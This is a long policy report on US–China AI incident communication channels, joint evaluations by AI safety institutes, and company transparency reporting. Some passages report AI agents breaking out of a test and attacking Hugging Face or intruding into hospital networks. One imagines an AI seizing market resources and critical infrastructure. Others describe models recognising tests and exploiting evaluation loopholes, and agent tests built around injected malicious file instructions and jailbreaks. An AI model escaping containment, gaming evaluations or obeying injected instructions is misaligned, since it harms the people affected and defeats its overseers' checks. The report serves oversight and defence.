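Governments could build a new hotline for AI incidents, but adding them to an existing one would be quicker. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) points to the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents over the hotline they already had. The United States and China could sign a similar agreement for AI and use their leaders' hotline of 1998 or their military line of 2008. But neither line has staff who could explain what an AI agent was doing or judge how serious the incident was.

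Karson and Koh therefore prefer a dedicated civilian channel, with a diplomatic and a technical body at each end. On the American side, the State Department would lead, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI safety institute. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notifications with Moscow. CAISI tests models before release under agreements with the main American developers, so its staff would know whom to call at each company.

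On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, which oversees security assessments of models before release. The CAC is close to the political leadership, so it may be able to act faster than a diplomat who has to ask for instructions. Karson and Koh also mention letting the CAC lead, which would immediately connect the channel to technical experts. Because the CAC is both a party organ and a state body, they specify that it would take part as a state body.

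Bessent and He could approve the rules and leave the daily work to these agencies, since a channel run from the trade talks would probably have no engineers.

Military incidents need a separate channel, because a civilian officer cannot explain why a navy drone has left its course. IAPS proposes adapting existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world, and creating subgroups that include technical officials, industry and cyber specialists. Duty officers on each channel should have the other channel's number, because the first report of an incident may not show whether the system was military.

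The practical requirements are modest. Washington is 12 or 13 hours behind Beijing, so an afternoon message from one capital arrives in the middle of the night in the other. Each end needs an officer on duty at all hours who can read both languages and reach a technical specialist within an hour. The officer also needs permission to acknowledge messages and answer simple questions without asking a minister.

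### Proving that a message is genuine

A forged message could cause the crisis that the channel is meant to prevent. Someone might announce an attack that never happened, or send a reassuring message during a real one. AI has made forgery easier, including on voice calls, which are what most people imagine a hotline to be. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2023 about interactive deepfakes that can hold a conversation in a copied voice, pausing in the right places.

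Typed messages, like those on the Washington–Moscow hotline, are safer as the main form of communication. Each end can attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the other end can check. Officials would exchange the matching public keys in person. A signature shows which key was used, but someone who has stolen the key or broken into the duty officer's computer can also sign messages.

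The recipient of an urgent notice should check its signature and also call back on a number the two sides exchanged earlier, never one given in the message. The call only needs to confirm that the duty officer sent that particular notice, so it can take a minute. The channel's equipment should run separately from the agencies' ordinary networks, since an AI agent might already be inside those. If the signature check fails, the recipient should treat the message as unconfirmed and ask through the embassy, because a real warning can arrive with a broken signature.

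### Protecting secrets and unpatched weaknesses

The 2023 workshop also left open how parties could report accurately while respecting intellectual property and users' privacy. Shoker and colleagues list safeguards used in other industries, including removing names from data, encryption, access controls, confidentiality agreements, security audits and trusted third parties. Several of these work poorly between rival governments. A confidentiality agreement does little if no court can enforce it, and the US and Chinese governments would struggle to find a third party they both trusted with a developer's records.

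Leaving information out is more reliable. The hospital needs the times, the addresses, the systems affected and advice on what to disconnect. It does not need to know how the company trained its model or what else the model can do. Patient data should stay out of the channel, since the hospital can find the records itself with a reference number.

The sender faces a harder choice when the warning involves an unpatched flaw. Suppose the agent got into the hospital through software that thousands of other organizations use, including some in the sender's own country. If the sender describes the flaw, the other government's hackers could exploit it before the manufacturer has a fix. If the sender doesn't, the hospital may block one way in and leave others open.

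The notice could name the product and a temporary precaution, such as taking a service offline, while the sender gives details of the flaw only to the manufacturer. The sender would release those details to the other government when a patch is available, or after a fixed period if the manufacturer does nothing. Naming the product still gives a skilled attacker a hint. If the flaw is in a widely used system and there is no easy precaution, the sender may reasonably decide to wait a few days before sending the notice. The agreement should allow this, because officials will do it anyway.

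There is some reason to think the two governments could cooperate here. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China to rate the chance of productive dialogue on twelve topics. They rated only two as better than even: nuclear risk and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The sample is tiny and comes from his own contacts, but they were the more sceptical of the two groups he polled. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how it protects sensitive information.

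### When to bring in leaders

Presidents can make commitments that duty officers cannot, but their involvement turns a technical problem into a political one. Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure. For most other incidents, Karson and Koh want the notice to reach technical staff without first going through political leaders.

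Apart from Sisson's cases, three events would justify waking a leader: a death toll that the public will soon hear about, a sign that the recipient is preparing to retaliate, and an urgent notice that no one acknowledges within an hour or two. In the last case, the sender should try a minister and then the leaders' hotline. The parties should write these triggers down, so that a call from the White House does not in itself suggest that the Americans are hiding something worse.

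Some incidents would allow very little time. In a scenario Ruhl imagines, Beijing and Washington have only minutes to respond after China learns that an AI system in a third country is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Two leaders probably could not agree on anything useful in that time if their staff had never discussed such a case. The technical officers would need a short list of steps they are allowed to take at once, such as asking domestic companies to cut off the system's access to computing power.

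### Drills

If the channel is used only for emergencies, its staff will be untrained when one occurs. Karson and Koh propose regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel in use. The routine notices suggested above would serve this purpose and give each side practice in reading the other's terms.

The simplest drill is to send a message, clearly marked as a test, at an unannounced hour. The drill should measure the time until a qualified person answers, since an automatic acknowledgement shows only that the equipment works. Each government should also test its link to its own companies by asking a developer, without warning, whether one of its AI agents contacted a given address the previous week. The Medicare case suggests that this second drill would produce the worst results, but neither government has to share them with the other.

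The two sides could talk through an invented incident together about once a year. Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent conflicts, has suggested joint crisis simulations as part of wider US–Chinese defence dialogues. A good scenario would include a first notice that turns out to be wrong, since staff need to practise sending and receiving corrections. Using invented companies and models would let both sides take part without revealing how they respond to real intrusions.

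### How a channel can fail

A false alarm may lead the other government to prepare for an attack that is not happening, or to start ignoring warnings. The receiving side can also make errors. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's summary of an analysis in the American magazine The National Interest, an AI-assisted intelligence report on 26 September 2026 misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials discovered the error. This account is second-hand and needs confirmation. If it is accurate, a question to Beijing might have exposed the mistake sooner, but American officials may have been unwilling to reveal what they thought they knew.

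Crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has usually failed because calls went unanswered. Besides the unanswered call of 2023, Karson and Koh list calls on the leaders' hotline that went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision near Hainan in 2001. A written notice gets through even when no one wants to talk, and civilian staff may be less likely than military officers to be ordered to break off contact. But neither feature would stop a leadership from going silent to show displeasure.

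Companies can also withhold information about incidents from their own governments. Khaleej Times quotes Chan as saying that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Companies in any country have a similar reason to stay quiet if they expect to lose customers or face investigation. The 2023 workshop left open what incentive companies would have to report. The best available answer is probably that outsiders often find out anyway, as they did with Tencent's agents, and a company that reports first can at least correct the worst interpretation.

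Either government might also use the channel to gather intelligence. The recipient of a notice learns something about what the sender can detect and how fast. Questions can be worse, because Beijing could ask every week whether an American company was testing agents and learn a good deal about the industry from the answers. Each question should therefore refer to a specific event, with a time and an affected system, and the other side should be free to limit its answer to "yes", "no" or "still checking".

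Because a warning is also an admission, the recipient could read it out at a press conference or use it to justify sanctions, which would make the sender hesitate to send another. The parties can promise not to publish warnings or cite them as evidence against the sender. The promise should cover only the text of the warning, because a government still has to tell its citizens about the incident itself, such as a hospital losing its records. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification mechanism, so no one could enforce even this limited promise. A government that broke it would mainly risk receiving no warning the next time an agent enters its networks.

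Finally, a third party could exploit the channel. Shoker and colleagues note that hotlines become more complicated with three major military powers, because one may benefit from interfering in a crisis between the other two. A state or a criminal group could use a stolen American model to attack a Chinese target and leave evidence that points to the model's developer. The developer would find no record of the attack in its own logs, and Washington's truthful denial would look false to Beijing. The two governments would then need a way to compare evidence that each can verify for itself.

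## Testing models jointly

In joint testing, bodies from several states evaluate the same model with a shared method and compare the results. If an AI agent is suspected of breaking into a hospital network, for example, a joint test can help establish whether the model behind it is capable of doing so, but not who ordered the intrusion. Institutes that have tested together also know how to read each other's results, which saves time when one of them has to interpret a warning from abroad.

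### The network of AI safety institutes

The best-documented joint tests come from a network of AI safety institutes and similar offices that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) quotes their promise to share research findings, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which leaves each institute free to decide what to send.

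In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in. American officials hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the name, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute.

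The network's name changed more than its work, which had focused on how to measure models since its first exercise. The network is unlikely to give governments a public verdict on whether a model is safe.

### How a joint test works

Suppose the institutes of the two countries in the hospital case want to know how good the agent's underlying model is at breaking into hospital networks. They would have to do the following:

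1. Agree on the question. "Is the model dangerous?" is too broad. "How often can it get from a hospital's public website to its patient records without human help?" gives both teams something to count.
2. Choose the model and the tasks. Both teams need exactly the same version of the model. This is easiest with open weights, because each team can run its own copy.
3. Fix the settings. These include the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, the rules for scoring, and the limit on tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The teams also have to set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.
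4. Run the test separately, without seeing each other's scores.
5. Compare the scores, and exchange code and transcripts if they differ.
6. Publish the method and as much of the result as is safe, including tests that found nothing.

Rivals have a particular reason to write down the first three steps before anyone runs the model, because each could otherwise suspect the other of choosing the settings that gave the answer it wanted. After their first exercise, the network's members discussed registering their plans in this way.

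### Three exercises, 2024–2025

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four, all anonymous |
| Tasks | Public tests of school maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful and harmless prompts in five categories | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking |
| Languages | Fourteen, in the knowledge test | Ten | Nine, for leaks and fraud |
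| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia | Singapore, France and South Korea for leaks and fraud; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for hacking |

The first exercise used easy tests because the institutes wanted to learn how to work together. Teams from Singapore, the US and the UK gave the same model the same school maths problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing code and logs, they found they had extracted the final answer from the model's output in different ways and set different limits on the output's length. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8, as reported in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the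 International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

On the reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts to see how much the wording mattered. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its prompt. It scored 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. Each score is correct for the prompt used, but the highest is usually the most relevant to what an attacker could do with a model, because an attacker will also refine the prompt.

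The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. It used 699 English prompts and more than 6,000 translations by the institutes into nine other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were generally slightly weaker but within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, and strongest against violations of intellectual property. The paper names the two models tested but does not reveal which results belong to which.

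Results remained hard to compare across languages. A literal translation can make a natural request sound odd, and some prompts referred to Japanese media figures whom other readers would not know. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, responses tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so counting refusals could mislead. In some languages, including Malay and Cantonese, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Few people checked each language, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The published results come from a single run per language.

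The third exercise tested agents. In one half, led by Singapore, two agents received about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information, along with simulated tools such as a file reader. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some asked directly for something harmful, and an agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to ignore while still doing its job. The rest were ambiguous or carried a hidden risk. For example, an agent asked to email someone might find two people of that name in the address book, and it could pass by asking which one the user meant.

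The agents passed about 40 per cent of the tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which covers both halves of the exercise. For a few combinations of model and type of risk, the pass rate reached 60 to 70 per cent. The comparable pass rate in the second exercise, which used ordinary conversation, was about 99 per cent. Agents may well be harder to make safe, but these figures do not measure by how much, since the models and topics also changed. On the ambiguous tasks, an agent also failed if it could not use the tools, so some failures reflect poor tool use rather than unsafe behaviour. The datasets that Seah and colleagues list add up to 158 English tasks, so most of the 1,500 tasks are probably translations of these, which makes the sample smaller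 than it looks.

Two other AI models also judged the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with human annotators in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were more lenient than the annotators. An institute could use such a model to sort thousands of transcripts, but not to issue a finding that a rival government will scrutinize.

The other half of the exercise, led by Britain, tested two open models on hacking problems. The British, European and Australian teams began with identical settings, including ten attempts per problem and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied them. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. More worryingly, the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the problems they failed. The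 problems were still solvable, but the test may have underestimated the models. A government that relied on such a score could unknowingly give a neighbour false reassurance.

The members did not contribute equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces each institute's documented role in all three exercises and finds that those that led also ran the models. Kenya progressed from annotating answers to writing tasks on phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model, though it may have been able to. A state that only translates and annotates has to trust whoever ran the test. The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third.

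In November 2026, Adan and colleagues counted only these three published exercises. The network has therefore published no joint results on any of the agents involved in that summer's incidents.

### When two scores differ

To answer the hospital question, two institutes might each let the agent attack a simulated hospital network 100 times, with one recording 40 successes and the other 52. Someone in each capital will want to know whether the 12-percentage-point gap means the other side's testers are incompetent or dishonest.

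The gap may simply be chance. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary if both institutes repeated the test, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −2 to 26. The interval includes zero, so the results are compatible with no difference. They are also compatible with a difference of 20 points, so the institutes should not announce that they agree either.

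The number of further runs depends on what they want to settle:

| Aim | Runs per institute |
|---|---|
| Just exclude zero, if the observed rates stay at exactly 40 and 52 per cent | 131 |
| Have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points | about 270 |
| Estimate the gap to within 5 points either way | about 750 |

The second figure is the better target, though it requires about 170 more runs each. The first requires only 31 more, but if the true gap is 12 points, a test of that size would detect it only about half the time. The institutes should set the total before they resume. If they add runs until the interval excludes zero and then stop, they have a good chance of finding a difference that does not exist. Since the first result prompted them to continue, running 270 new runs each and analysing only those would be cleaner still.

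This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Ten attempts at each of ten simulated hospitals do not amount to 100 independent tests, because one badly defended hospital can account for ten successes. Testers in the third exercise used a statistical model that adjusts for this grouping. If results vary a lot between hospitals, the institutes will learn more from building new simulated hospitals than from attacking the old ones again.

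Repeating a test also cannot show why teams got different results. If the teams in the first exercise had only repeated their maths test, they would have become more confident in a difference caused by their own software. The institutes should therefore compare settings and read some transcripts before they pay for another 170 runs.

### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the network listed eight points of agreement, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state what a test is for and report their methods so that others can repeat the test. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in normal use. They should check the quality of their data, for instance by reading transcripts, and describe each test separately. They should give uncertainty estimates, consider different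 languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

The eight points are uncontroversial, but they don't specify a score at which a model becomes dangerous. Two institutes could follow all of them, get the same result and still disagree about whether to warn anyone.

The five open questions are harder:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
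- what to test first when money and staff are short
- what to share and what to withhold
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it

The last question is directly relevant to incidents. The agent in the hospital's network consisted of a model, a set of tools and somebody's instructions, so testing the model alone might not reproduce what the agent did.

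Members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first best-practice guidance, which is for outside evaluators. Some also published their own answers to the open questions, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes. France's institute advises evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with a cheap version of the test. Canada's institute favors maximum transparency about aims and methods, but would withhold sensitive datasets on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, as well as details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing test questions also lets them leak into the training data of later models, which can then score well without being any more capable. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

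### Who may see the findings

Thurnherr's proposal on sharing covers the British and American institutes, which had the best access to advanced models. Before sending information to the network, each institute would ask whether it is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share the information. If either is clearly yes, the institute should not share it with the whole network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. The institute should decide all other cases individually.

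The first three columns below follow this proposal, with some categories combined. The last column extends the proposal to a rival outside the network, a case Thurnherr does not cover.

| Information | Trusted ally | All members | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results for a released model | Usually | Case by case | Overall scores on harmless public tests |
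| Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Usually | Case by case | No |
| Results for an unreleased model | Possibly | Not by default | No |
| Access to an unreleased model | Possibly | Not by default | No |
| Model weights and trade secrets | Rarely | No | No |

Sharing has practical benefits for the sender. If institutes use similar methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the most lenient country. Members can also avoid repeating each other's work. The main drawback is that a developer may stop cooperating with its own institute if it learns that its secrets are circulating among ten governments, especially where no law requires it to cooperate. Some duplicated work is worth funding because it guards against the research "monoculture" that Thurnherr warns of, in which every institute adopts the same methods and therefore misses the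 same problems.

Thurnherr would also keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies away from the network by default, because the reports could show thieves how to steal a model. The incident channel can still carry warnings that leave out such details.

Britain and the United States have tested an unreleased model together at least once. Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, their institutes ran what NIST calls "separate but complementary tests" on the model and gave the company their findings. Splitting the work let them cover more abilities in a limited time, but when only one institute tests an ability, no one else has checked the score.

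### Access to unreleased models

UK AISI can test American models before release because companies let it, and events in 2026 showed how easily the US government can interrupt that access. In June, an executive order gave the government a "voluntary" first look at certain new models, ahead of any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular AI model.

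It is less clear whether this affected foreign institutes. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch on 9 June, so that work was already done. The order's wording would also have covered British testers, so any tests of the two models still under way on 12 June probably had to stop, unless Washington made an unannounced exception. No institute has said publicly that it lost access. The restriction was temporary, and UK AISI later published findings on Mythos 5.

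Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had excluded the institute from pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, who directs the institute, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

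Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official's explanation that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House had reportedly reversed course by 12 October, after British lobbying (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to The Telegraph). Britain's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of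 any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. But the United States has jurisdiction over most of the companies whose models the institute wants to test. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That could help governments with no evaluators of their own, but he cannot promise them access to a model that the US government tells a company to withhold.

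An institute that depends on voluntary access should ask for written terms on how much notice it will get before access ends, whether it may finish a test already under way, and whether it can keep and publish its findings. An American company could not promise to ignore an order from its government, but it could promise to tell the institute about the order at once. Open-weight models are more dependable for joint exercises, because nobody can switch off a copy that an institute already holds. But these exercises will leave out closed models, including those that broke into foreign networks in 2026.

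### Testing without China

China is not a member of the network, though it has people who do similar work. NIST lists countering authoritarian influence among the aims of US participation. China therefore looks unlikely to be invited under the present US administration, and if it were, other members might hesitate to share sensitive results.

China could take part in a joint test without joining the network. Members can already run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, and Chinese evaluators can do the same with Llama or Gemma. The prompts from the network's second exercise are public and available in English and Mandarin. An American and a Chinese institute could each choose one open model from its own country. They could then agree on settings, run both models with those prompts and exchange only the overall scores.

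Both governments would find out whether their testers can work to the same method, though neither would learn much about the other's best systems. If the scores differed, the two teams would have to share some code to find out why, as the Americans, British and Singaporeans did in 2024. It would be useful to learn whether their governments let them do so before anyone relied on the two institutes in a real incident.

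## Exchanging and publishing reports

An urgent warning has to arrive within hours, but a routine report can take months to write. Routine reports show other governments what normal practice looks like, so that they can notice when something changes, and put claims on record that can be checked against later events. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) stated that the company ran "certain types of testing" in secure environments, with restricted access, audit logging and monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement may well have been accurate, but a foreign official who had read it would know to ask whether this test ran in such an environment and, if so, which control failed.

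### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

OpenAI filed that report under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of seven large democracies, started in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. By December the G7 had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its eleven actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognize AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code. Since February 2025, the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire. The first version had 39 questions on risks, security, transparency, governance, content labelling, safety research and benefits to society.

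By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organizations:

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

Most of these organizations do not build advanced AI. They include a Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both years, but Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer are missing. In the first round, an organization had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule appears to exclude Chinese companies.

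A foreign government can learn from these reports how a company organizes its safety work and whom it informs. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. An official investigating an intrusion at a developer would therefore know that its competitors may have heard about it.

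The government cannot tell from the reports whether the answers are true, because the OECD does not check them and tells companies to leave out confidential information. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports available in late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one was mainly about models, so two answers to the same question may describe different things. The reports also contained little evidence of whether the practices work. Companies rarely gave error rates or test scores to support their accounts of red teaming, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

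Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether a company does something but not how. But companies also have reasons to be vague. Admitting a weakness in public helps competitors and worries customers, and a company with poor practices benefits if nobody can compare it with others. Some smaller firms, however, used their reports partly to advertise their expertise in compliance.

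In May 2026 the OECD released a second version of the questionnaire, which it says is more structured, distinguishes model developers from companies that build applications or deploy AI, and takes account of agents (OECD, 2026). But *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's 100 largest companies, points out that companies still do not have to disclose which risks they face or which safeguard addresses each one. A company could describe its whole process for managing risk without mentioning that its agents might break into other people's networks.

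### Two answers to one question

Question 1c of the original questionnaire asked companies how they test whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage". The OECD published OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers within ten minutes of each other on 15 April 2025.

For example, before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Over several months, they tested versions of the model at different stages of training. OpenAI also listed outside bodies it had worked with, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing organizations, METR and Apollo.

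The whole answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a sentence referring readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. One version of the hub describes regular evaluations, work with outside experts on possible threats, and red teaming, although it introduces these as techniques the company ["may employ"]. But Anthropic updates the hub, and the page on its commitments now discusses compliance with SB 53, which California enacted more than five months after the filing. A reader who follows the reference today cannot assume that the page has the same text as in April 2025.

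OpenAI's answer is clearly better, but it mostly describes how much work OpenAI did. A foreign government would learn more from what the 100 red teamers found, what OpenAI changed as a result, and which findings would have stopped the launch. OpenAI linked to system cards for further detail, but the answer itself includes none of this. GPT-4o was also eleven months old by the time of this answer.

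A more useful answer might read like this (the details are invented):

> We tested the version we released on 22 May. In March and April, eleven people from two outside institutes tried to make it break into simulated company networks. It succeeded in 31 of 200 attempts. We had set a limit of 20 beforehand, so we postponed the launch by three weeks and restricted the model's tools. With the restrictions, it succeeded in 9 of 200. Both institutes have the full results. We have not tested it on hospital systems.

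A reader can judge other reports by the same features:

- **Version and date.** Without these, nobody can tell whether the answer applies to the model now in use.
- **Completed work.** The company keeps what it has done separate from what it intends to do.
- **A result and a limit.** A score means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the testers made and what score would have changed the company's decision.
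- **A named outsider** who can confirm the account.
- **A gap or failure.** A report that never mentions one probably leaves something out.
- **The answer itself,** on the page, with links only for further detail.

Bogen and colleagues would also have reports state who can stop a release, whether the safety team is independent of the product team, and what the board oversees. Some companies will refuse to publish a figure such as 31 out of 200 because it reveals what their model can do. They could still say whether the result was above or below their limit and what they did about it.

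### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a joint assessment by independent researchers, whereas company reports are developers' accounts of themselves. It covers what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition under Yoshua Bengio (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organizations, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil-society groups. The writers, not governments, decided which comments to accept. Under procedures published by the UK government, Bengio has the final say as chair, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

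The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from the European Union, the OECD, the UN and 29 states, including China, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Britain and much of western Europe. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing were among the senior advisers. The companies that reviewed the draft included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese developer.

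The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the panel and its rules, says the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. They should try to reach consensus, but can note dissenting views if differences remain. This makes the panel's report more credible than one that forces agreement. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so an American official cannot cite a passage as China's position merely because a Chinese expert sat on the panel.

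The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. American researchers still helped write the report, and American companies reviewed it, so the decision probably affected the report's content less than its standing in Washington. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's 2025 list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, but the US government now has no nominee on the panel.

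A foreign ministry can use the report to learn which risks researchers from many countries take seriously and borrow terms that a Chinese or Kenyan counterpart may already know. The report can also help it judge how far to trust other documents. For example, Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

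The ministry will not learn much about a particular rival from the report, because its writers synthesize existing research and have no special access to secret programmes. The report also goes out of date quickly. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concede that one edition a year is too slow, and they began publishing shorter updates between editions.

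The people involved have their own biases. A government nominee may try to soften a finding that embarrasses a domestic company, and companies may object to findings that could lead to regulation. Researchers who study catastrophic risks may give them more weight than other specialists would. The 2026 edition also covers less than the first, concentrating on risks from the most capable systems. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the UN's scientific panel deals with broader questions. These omissions are not a judgement that such problems are minor.

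### System cards as information for other governments

A government that cannot test a model before its release may depend on the developer's system card to find out what the model can do. The card can help it decide whether to warn hospitals or banks about a new kind of attack, and which outside testers to contact. But developers usually publish the card when they release the model, which leaves these governments little or no time to prepare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic's safety policy in late 2025 included a promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, the company's baseline set of safeguards. The quoted promise did not extend to other governments.

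Developers write system cards mainly for customers, researchers and regulators at home. They have commercial reasons to describe a model as highly capable and its safeguards as strong. They also have reasons to play down dangerous abilities, which could lead to export controls or delay a release. Some omissions are legitimate, since a full account of a successful jailbreak would help others repeat it. Even an honest developer may publish overly reassuring results if the model behaved better because it recognized that it was being tested.

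Passages in a system card can also be accurate but too general to be useful. Stanford University researchers who score companies on transparency ask how each developer acquires its training data. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini mentioned public information, data from partners, and material from users and trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this zero points. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic one point for a passage that also included a cut-off date, the use of paid contractors, and the rules its web crawler follows. Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI here, although it had been less specific in answering question 1c. Readers should therefore judge each answer separately rather than rely on a company's reputation for openness.

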